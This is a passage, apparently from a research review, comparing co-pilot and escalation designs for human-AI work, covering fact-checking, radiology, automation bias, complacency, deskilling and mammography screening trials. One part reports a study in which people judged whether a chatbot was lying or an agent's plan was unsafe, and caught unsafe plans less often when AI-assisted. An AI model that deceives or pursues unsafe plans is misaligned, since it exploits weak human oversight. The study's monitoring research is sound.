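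Showing people the AI's probability on escalated statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. The figures for V(x) explain why. Suppose the AI's probability is 50% for half the statements in the queue and 65% for the other half. People's accuracy averages 64.5% if they see the probability for each statement, and about 64% if they see only the queue's average. Agarwal and colleagues kept this conclusion in a later version of the paper.

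All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for people too. The co-pilot design did worse than in the first stage, possibly because the session was longer. Neither error changes the result that escalation ranks above the co-pilot design.

The researchers also calculated how accurate a computer could be if it combined the AI's probability with the person's own estimate in the best possible way. The result was 75.3%, only 0.4 points above escalation, so a better form of collaboration could have improved accuracy very little in this task.

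### Why people waste a good prediction

A fact-checker might override a good prediction because she trusts the AI too little or because she trusts herself too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by comparing how participants combined the AI's probability and their own evidence with how they should have combined them. Correcting participants' excessive trust in themselves would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Statements that participants reported as certainly false were true 29% of the time.

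Suppose, for example, that true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, and a participant's own search, taken alone, suggests 70%. The AI's odds are 1 to 4 and hers are 7 to 3. If the two sources of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives 7 to 12, or a 37% chance that the statement is true, so she should answer "false". The researchers estimated that participants raised the odds from their own evidence to the power of about 1.6 and the AI's to the power of 0.8, when both powers should have been 1. With those weights, she arrives at 56% and answers "true".

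Participants also worked less when the AI was more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI showed 100% than when it showed 50%. This did little damage. The researchers found a measurable loss in the quality of people's own evidence only on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where the loss lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points. But the typical participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, and vigilance research covers much longer periods of monitoring.

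### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied similar questions with professionals rather than fact-checkers paid 35 cents an answer. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford's hospitals. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019, which used only the X-ray.

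Radiologists differ widely in skill, so each worked under several conditions. Most assessed different patients in each condition. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These two groups let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

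Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided opinion would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

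When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they agreed no better with the specialists and took slightly longer. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, reduced their average gap from the specialists by 4%. The AI's average effect was close to zero because radiologists improved when the AI's probability for a disease was very low and got worse when it was in the middle range. About 48% of them did better with the AI on average, and neither experience nor unaided skill predicted which ones.

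One of the radiologists' errors was *underweighting the AI*. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is equally likely to be present or absent, and the AI provides new evidence that should raise the probability to 90%. At a weight of 0.26, she raises it to only about 64%. She loses most of the benefit but is still better off than she was without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is to underweight the AI can't be harmed by seeing its predictions.

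The harm came from treating overlapping evidence as independent. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so they often react to the same shadow. Suppose that a disease affects 15% of patients, and that the radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease. The AI estimates 30%. If she treats this as separate evidence, she raises her estimate, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it may well be a reason to lower hers. The data fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, when correct reasoning would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the evidence as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

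### Which X-rays should go to whom

The researchers then calculated the best way to allocate the X-rays. For each case, the hospital could use the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. They priced a reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, as the median radiologist's decisions implied. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best allocation has the AI decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists take part in only about 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without seeing the AI's probability.

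Reviewing every case was cheapest in the earlier high-stakes example, but that example assumed a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad cases. In the X-ray data, the AI did at least as well as the radiologists on roughly half of the cases, so having a radiologist review those cases would not have improved the results, even if the review were free.

This is weaker evidence for escalation than the fact-checking experiment, because the researchers calculated the result from separate readings. No radiologist read a queue of only the cases where the AI was uncertain, and such a queue might change how radiologists read. The researchers also analysed one disease at a time, and the AI gave few cases a probability above 80%. Trials in screening programmes are a more realistic test.

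### When people and AI together beat either alone

People who favor the co-pilot design often take for granted *complementarity*, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at noticing when it is wrong. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content, such as writing.

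The fact-checking results fit the pattern. People alone got 68.9%, the AI alone 73.3%, and people with the AI 72.3%. An organization's conclusion can therefore depend on which comparison it chooses. A vendor who compared assisted staff with unassisted staff would correctly report a gain, but that would not show that staff should review every case. A fair test of a co-pilot design also includes the AI deciding alone and the AI deciding only the cases it is sure about.

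Escalation also combines people and AI, and it produced complementarity, but only 1.6 points. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for larger gains on harder material. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a chatbot was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer. The AI models were Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

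Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Only the person was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A dispatcher who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Such a dispatcher would have scored 78% to 79% when choosing between a person and either model, but only about 75% when choosing between the two models.

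Shi and colleagues tried two ways of assisting people. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the others to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided question. The changes underneath were larger:

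| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (list of answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Human accuracy where Gemini was wrong (divided question) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the models were right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the divided question. So people moved towards the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they corrected it less often, though corrections were the reason for involving them. The share of unsafe plans that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the divided question. The researchers did not randomize the conditions, so these comparisons are observational, and the size of the effects is less certain than it looks.

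They also tried to build the dispatcher, using the models' and people's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

This is a problem for escalation, which depends on the same kind of sorting. The result is partly explained by the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues left out those on which models scored above 70%, so most of the routine cases that escalation would automate are missing. Calibration probably explains the rest. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers had calibrated the AI on statements from the same database. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to several kinds of question pooled together, then applied them to all kinds, including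 two that weren't used in the fitting. An organization that buys a general-purpose model and uses its confidence without checking it on its own cases is closer to the situation in Shi and colleagues' study.

### What to tell the reviewer of an escalated case

When an AI escalates a case to an agent, the screen can show the AI's answer, the fact that the AI was unsure, both or neither. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied these two pieces of information in an experiment with conservation data. They found that people were significantly more accurate when they knew the system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction.

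The economists' experiments gave mostly consistent results on the effect of showing people the AI's prediction. Seeing it on escalated statements barely helped the fact-checkers, and the radiologists performed worse when they saw a probability in the middle range, where most escalated cases lie. Hiding the AI's answer on these cases therefore seems to do little harm and may prevent some errors.

Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure is less clearly safe. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made treatment decisions with an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. Withholding the wrong advice restored some of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw it. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more patients who had the condition (false negatives). They may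 have taken the lack of a warning as mild reassurance, which would be a form of automation bias. The same message helped in the conservation experiment, so its effect probably depends on the task and on what people think an abstention means.

A more informative message would state how often cases in the queue are bad. On the invented day at the refund desk, 10% of all requests were bad, but 31% of the escalated ones were. An agent who still expects one bad request in ten will be too lenient. In the fact-checking experiment, people who didn't see the AI's probability were told the share of true statements in their queue, which was 57%, compared with 65% in the whole database. It is not known whether a figure like this would prevent the extra misses among clinicians, so a clinic should measure its miss rate on escalated cases with and without the message before adopting it.

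Organizations that must keep a person on every case can still choose how much detail the AI shows. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing the AI's exact probability with a few broad levels whose boundaries are carefully chosen. In an experiment with loan underwriters, preregistered as *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024), the right boundaries could improve decisions even though the underwriters received less information. This can work if people misread exact figures. For example, an underwriter who underreacts to "84% likely to repay" may respond more sensibly to "likely to repay".

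The best number of levels varies. Two levels, which amount to a plain recommendation, worked better than exact probabilities in Dreyfuss and Hoong's setting, where the underwriters knew nothing that the AI didn't. Agarwal and colleagues point out that automation would have done even better there if it had been allowed. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels did as well as the exact figure (72.5% against 72.3%). Coarse levels are therefore a reasonable choice for an AI that advises, but escalation still does better where it is possible.

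### What would change with better AI

GPT-4o and the 2019 X-ray classifier are both far behind current systems. A more accurate AI produces more probabilities near 0% and 100%, where fact-checkers did worse than the AI. If people keep responding to a given probability in the same way, escalation's advantage over the co-pilot design will grow, and fewer cases will need a person. The boundaries of 33% and 69%, the gain of 2.6 points and the 51% of X-rays that needed a radiologist are each specific to the AI and task studied. The boundaries also rest on the assumption that accepting a false statement is as bad as rejecting a true one.

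Better AI could also remove the need for people in the uncertain cases. The fact-checkers used outside sources for 64% of statements, while GPT-4o could not search the web. The radiologists' useful extra information was the clinical history, which the classifier didn't have. If the AI gets access to the same sources, people may not be able to settle the remaining uncertain cases either, and then full automation would be as accurate as escalation. A refund agent who can telephone the customer has an advantage that is harder to remove. In both experiments, reviewers added value through information the AI lacked, so an organization should ask what its own reviewers can find out that the AI can't.

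The findings about how people weigh evidence are more likely to last because they don't depend on how good the AI is, but the groups made different errors. Fact-checkers overrated their own evidence, radiologists discounted the AI's, and the people in Shi and colleagues' study accepted the AI's mistakes. All three groups had trouble telling which of the AI's answers to reject. A better AI makes that harder in one respect, because its wrong answers are rarer and may be less obvious.

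All of these people had little time with the AI, and staff who use one system for months could learn where it fails. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) suggests that they would learn slowly. In its experiment, 240 participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that the evidence justified. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who raised her estimate of the AI's accuracy by 10 points while checking grammar would start out expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate when planning a trip.

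Learning also requires feedback. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, which is more feedback than most staff get. A refund agent, for example, almost never hears about a wrong payment. Even so, the fact-checkers' accuracy at a given probability hardly changed with practice. The sessions were too short to rule out improvement over months, but an organization that expects its reviewers to learn should show them how their decisions turned out.

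An organization that already runs a co-pilot can estimate V(x) for its own staff without an experiment. For a random sample of cases, it needs the probability that the AI displayed, the person's decision, and the right answer, which an independent check can supply. It can then group the cases by the AI's probability and compare the person's accuracy with the AI's in each group, weighting errors by severity if some are worse than others. The groups in which the AI does better are candidates for automation, and the others should stay with people. The records should come from ordinary working weeks, because staff who know they are taking part in a test may check more carefully than usual.

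## Experiments on human attention and complacency

In the high-stakes example, full review is cheaper than escalation unless reviewers miss more than 85% of the bad cases that the AI rated as safe. Experiments on attention give some idea of how close people come to that miss rate.

### Why checking fades

Suppose an agent in the co-pilot design is reviewing the 700 refund requests that the AI is confident about, seven of which are bad. If he reads every file properly, at three minutes each, he finds an error about once in five hours. His reading changes nothing in the other 99 files, and meanwhile calls come in and the queue grows. So he begins to save his attention for work that seems to need it, and only glances at the AI's figure before pressing "pay", even when the request is bad.

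*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this with a recruiter who can either accept what the AI's signal implies about a candidate or spend effort C to find out the truth, where a correct decision is worth 1. She investigates only if, given the signal, the candidate's chance of being good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she investigates candidates with a chance between 10% and 90% and accepts the AI's signal for the rest. A more precise AI puts more candidates outside that range, so she investigates fewer.

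In this model, the recruiter and AI together make no errors when the AI is worthless, because the recruiter investigates everyone, and none when the AI is perfect. Errors occur only between these extremes, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The model assumes that the recruiter's effort always reveals the truth. If her judgment is fallible, she gains less from staying alert.

The model also treats inattention as a choice, though some of it probably isn't. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice doesn't fix it.

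### Flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a version with 24 participants in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the system always caught the same number, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

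The two groups started out similar. The group with the changeable system was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the system missed, while the group with the constant system continued to catch few of them. In the 1993 paper, the difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. In the 1992 version, the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

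Whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. A pure cost-benefit account has trouble explaining this, since people should watch a system that fails seven times in ten minutes much more closely than one that fails twice. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted that people would form a view of an unchanging system early on and then stop revising it. If they are right, an AI with a steady error rate can make its reviewers complacent even when the rate is high.

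In the 1993 experiments, complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the system was. So competition for attention was at least partly the cause, and an agent who reviews refunds between phone calls is more prone to complacency than one who only reviews refunds.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights, which together included 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail but told them that the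 gauges never failed.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which the aid stayed silent, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Psychologists call these misses *errors of omission*. Students with the aid also made *errors of commission*, which means they followed wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six they were given. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

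High trust in the aid doesn't seem to explain these errors. The students thought it was right a little over 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still failed to check the gauges.

Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid does net harm only if an error on one of the 12 is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error. A co-pilot can therefore raise average accuracy while making people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

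Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

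### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorizing breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

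| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of these images right, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. An AI that errs on 30% of images after a perfect start would also be unusual. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

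A University of Nottingham study included that missing baseline and tested a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The analysis covered 60 cases. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Among healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

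So the AI's missing marks were more dangerous than its false ones, perhaps because readers can examine a mark and reject it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked slightly less intently at the cancers the AI had missed, with their eyes settling on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. That change is small next to the 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of these cancers and judged them less suspicious because the AI hadn't marked them.

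### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or no AI, and told those who had an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

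The recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% AI, were more likely to choose the candidates their AI recommended, and were less accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that an organization may sometimes do best with a lower-quality AI.

The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The two groups with AI differed significantly only on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, and that difference was barely significant. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways besides the accuracy figure. For example, the better one was described as having performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording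 may have produced some of the effect.

His main objection is that the better AI would have scored 85% without a recruiter. Recruiters who copied it every time would have scored 85% too. The actual recruiters scored more than 10 points lower, so in every 100 decisions they must have overturned at least 10 more right answers than wrong ones. The experiment is decent evidence that people work less hard alongside a better AI, but it is a poor reason to buy a worse one, because most of the loss came from recruiters giving good advice too little weight rather than too much.

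### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when no AI is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This *low-prevalence effect* matters to any screening job, because most bags contain no weapon and most mammograms show no cancer.

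Escalation should reduce the effect in the reviewers' queue. At the refund desk, an agent who works only on escalated requests finds a problem in nearly one file in three. The effect is a greater danger for the auditors who check a sample of automatic payments. Only about 1% of those payments are wrong, so the auditors' task resembles the hardest condition in Wolfe's experiment. If they miss 30% of the wrong payments, they will measure a true error rate of 1% as 0.7%.

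An AI's marks can help people find rare targets if the marks are accurate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes earlier experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced people's tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare, while inaccurate marks led them to miss more cancers.

### Language models

A language model's fluent sentences could make wrong advice more persuasive than a wrong score or a misplaced mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. Experiments do show that doctors follow wrong advice from language models.

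The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

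Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's recommendations were faulty, so the loss on those cases may have been around 28 points if the planted errors did no harm on the others. Both groups had AI, so the gap reflects both physicians who were misled and physicians who only lost the benefit of good advice. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

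*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

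### How the risk differs between the designs

The experiments give rough estimates of how often people miss the AI's errors under the co-pilot design. The miss rates were 41% and 65% in Skitka's simulator, and 61% for the cancers that the Nottingham AI overlooked. Under escalation, people miss all of the AI's confident errors because nobody reviews those cases. A complacent reviewer still catches more errors than no reviewer, so complacency alone doesn't show that escalation is better. It does mean that an organization gets less for the money it spends on review.

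In the high-stakes example, suppose reviewers miss 61% of the bad cases among those the AI rates as safe and 20% of the bad cases among the rest. Reviewing everything then costs about $1.1 million and escalation about $1.3 million. Full review is still cheaper, but by less than before.

But reviewers may miss more errors in practice than they did in the experiments. The experimental sessions were short, and the AI was wrong in 12% to 50% of the cases. In the example, only 1% of the cases that look safe are bad, and staff would review such cases for months. Both differences could raise the miss rate towards the 85% at which escalation becomes cheaper. An organization with high stakes therefore needs to measure its own reviewers' miss rate rather than rely on one from a laboratory.

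Escalation creates a different problem for the people who remain. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people with the tiring work of monitoring and the tasks that designers couldn't automate. They no longer practise the ordinary work, yet they have to step in when something unusual happens. She concluded that they need more training than before, though a buyer might expect them to need less.

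At the refund desk, an agent who joins after the change may never handle a plain, valid request. He would then learn what suspicious files look like, but not how much harmless variation there is among ordinary ones. This is an inference from Bainbridge's argument. Working only on hard cases could also make an agent better at them.

The best-known clinical evidence on loss of skill comes from an AI that advises doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help doctors find polyps. It examined only colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

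The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. It compared different patients before and after, the centres performed more colonoscopies in the later period, and there were no comparison centres without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, which would be easier to reverse. But if the AI caused the fall, keeping a person on every case isn't enough to preserve that person's skill.

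### Countermeasures and what they cost

Simple measures have had modest results. In another simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid's wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag). Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. An organization may therefore gain little from paying two people to review the same AI recommendation, a problem that two radiologists avoid by reading a scan independently.

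Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

*Deciding before seeing the AI's answer* forces the reviewer to form her own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they only saw a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave lower ratings to the versions that worked best.

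Reviewers can still abandon a good first answer after seeing the AI's. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and the students didn't seem able to tell helpful influence from harmful. Using the AI as a second reader is safer than letting the same person revise her answer. Either way, the organization gives up nearly all the time the AI could have saved, because a person must read every file in full.

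*Planted test cases* come from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare and gives reviewers feedback they usually lack. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that regular short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

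The refund desk would have to plant about 70 fake bad requests a day to raise the share of bad requests among the 700 confident ones from 1% to 10%. If the agents' miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as in the search for tools, they would catch about one more real wrong payment a day. At $4 a review, checking the planted files would cost $280 and save $100. At the high-stakes prices, checking the same 70 files would cost $3,500 and save $100,000. The effect on real reviewers could be smaller, and the planted cases have to resemble the errors the AI makes. But the desk can also use planted cases to measure its reviewers' miss rate, so a high-stakes desk should probably use them even if they don't improve attention.

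*Explanations* are software designers' most popular remedy, but they have a weak record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. They also take reviewers extra time to read. In the haematology study, asking the language model to reason step by step didn't repair the harm from biased output either. Explanations seem most useful when they point to something the reviewer can check quickly, such as the invoice line where the AI found an amount.

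*Limiting workload* has good support from the simulator experiments, in which complacency appeared only when people had to do other tasks at the same time. A desk can give its reviewers uninterrupted periods by hiring someone else to answer the phone. Designers should also count the work that an AI adds. In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on images with four or more.

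The evidence for *rotation* is less direct. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, participants alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the automation. They showed no lasting loss when they took the task back, and they did somewhat better on some of their other tasks while the automation was helping, though practice reduced that benefit. The experiment didn't test whether rotation restores attention to the AI's errors. Since complacency set in after about 20 minutes in the simulator, frequent changes of task seem worth trying, though each handover takes some time.

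Under escalation, rotation can also protect skill. If the desk mixes its 70 daily audit files, unlabeled, into the ordinary reviewers' queue, the reviewers keep practicing on routine requests and can't tell which files the AI was confident about. This takes three and a half hours of staff time a day, which a desk that already audits spends anyway. It also lowers the share of bad requests in the queue from 31% to about 25%, still far above the level at which Wolfe's participants missed the most.

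## Clinical trials in which AI clears cases or reduces human reading

The experiments on attention used short sessions and mostly test cases. Tests in breast screening have been larger and longer, and have involved real patients. Hospitals in several countries have screened hundreds of thousands of women using different ways of dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists. In some arrangements the AI can only flag a scan for another look, and in one it clears most scans without a radiologist.

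### How screening works without AI

In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently, which is called *double reading*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. Each radiologist views four images, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and they recall the woman for more tests only if the suspicion remains. Every 1,000 women in the study required 2,000 readings. About 118 of the women had their scans discussed, 42 came back for tests and 6 had cancer.

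Researchers can report the *detection rate* (cancers found per 1,000 women) and the *recall rate* within months. Neither measures missed cancers, which appear as *interval cancers*, diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. Counting these takes about two years. A higher detection rate is not entirely a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. This is a particular concern with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

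### AI as an extra reader or a replacement for one

An AI has the least authority when two radiologists read every scan as usual and the AI can only send extra cases for review. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) found that this approach could detect 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women in Hungary. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a similar gain in Aberdeen, where routine screening found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women and the AI helped find another 11.

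This arrangement adds to the radiologists' work, but it also shows how often an AI may be unable to read a scan. In Aberdeen, a computer fault kept 4,992 women's scans from reaching the AI. The AI left about 10% of the scans it did receive unread because they met its exclusion criteria. A clinic that gives readings to an AI needs radiologists who can take over at short notice.

The AI can also replace one of the two radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologist and AI also recalled 4% fewer women.

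### MASAI: one reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of *MASAI* (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on scans that scored 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

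Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and that its radiologists found 29% more cancers. The main outcome was interval cancers, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers). The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning at most 20% worse than standard reading, a margin chosen in advance. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. An increase of more than 18% is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

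Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Since randomization made the groups similar, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have been found at a later screening or never. Earlier treatment may help women whose cancers would have been found later, but it doesn't help those whose cancers would never have come to light.

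The mix of interval cancers is more encouraging. The AI group had fewer large ones (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

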